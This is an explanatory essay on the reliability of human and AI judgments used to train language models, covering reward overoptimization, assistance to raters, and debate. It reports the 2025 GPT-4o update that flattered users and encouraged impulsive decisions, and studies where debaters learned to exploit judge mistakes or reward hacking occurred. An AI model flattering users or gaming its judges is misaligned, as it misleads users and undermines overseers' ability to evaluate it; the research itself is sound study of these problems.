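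Direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality.

How far training can safely go depends on how many comparisons the raters have made. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, replaced the raters with a reward model of 70 billion parameters and collected up to 300,000 of its choices. They found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

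√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. If K is larger than ln M, the extra freedom adds nothing and risks over-optimization. More comparisons help, but slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles ln M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

None of these curves measures the raters' own mistakes, because the judge's opinion counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Raters who overlook a kind of error would keep approving answers that contain it while real quality fell, so a developer relying on their ratings might not notice that training had gone on too long.

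### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In that assessment, the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

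The automatic tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive ratings.

This shows that training on approval can make a widely used model worse, but it isn't clear evidence about paid raters. A user who clicks thumbs-up is reacting to an answer about her own life or work, and may enjoy being told she is right. A paid rater usually judges other people's conversations, following written instructions, and has less reason to reward flattery. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, but doubt that the reading experiment shows how often training on paid raters' judgments misleads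 people.

People who were looking for the sycophancy could also see it. Within days of the release, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. The ratings had measured whether users liked an answer, not whether it was good for them.

### Do practice, tools and AI advice help?

Better working conditions might correct mistakes that raters make because they lack time or knowledge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to use online research to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time at first, and 82.7% of the time when the researchers retested the same pool of workers after they had gained practice.

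An AI fact-checker was more accurate overall, at 87.7%, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of showing workers the fact-checker's output. On the difficult sentences, only one significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual workers. It showed search results and quotations from sources, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. When workers also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better where the fact-checker was right and worse where it was wrong. The combined accuracy on all sentences reached 91.3% with majority votes from workers who saw only the evidence. But once the workers had more practice,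 the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the fact-checker's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues reported a similar problem with newer models. They tested 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Without help, the majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. They chose sets of questions that were hard for models, so the results may not apply to easier work.

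In one form of help, raters saw up to three of Claude's candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on questions that Claude had answered wrongly when working alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the others it rose by 7.3 points. In another form, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and answered most of them itself. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini had answered wrongly fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove that the help caused these changes.

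If the help did cause them, it could make raters less useful for training even when it improves their average accuracy, because raters who adopt the model's mistakes will reward those mistakes.

Talking with a model can lead to the same kind of deference. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning an older OpenAI model. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers beforehand made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

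Debate has produced a more encouraging result. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterward. When a single copy argued for only one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy didn't improve. Weighted votes by groups of people who had read a debate were 65.3% accurate, up from 45.8%.

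The initial figures are low because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Even after a debate, an individual was only somewhat more accurate than a coin flip. Jain and colleagues had also shown workers opposing arguments, which didn't help with the difficult sentences. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges as well. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

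Better judgments should lead to better models, but none of these four studies tested this by training a model on the judgments it collected. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies of training with AI judges, both cited by Carro and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge made debaters more accurate in mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
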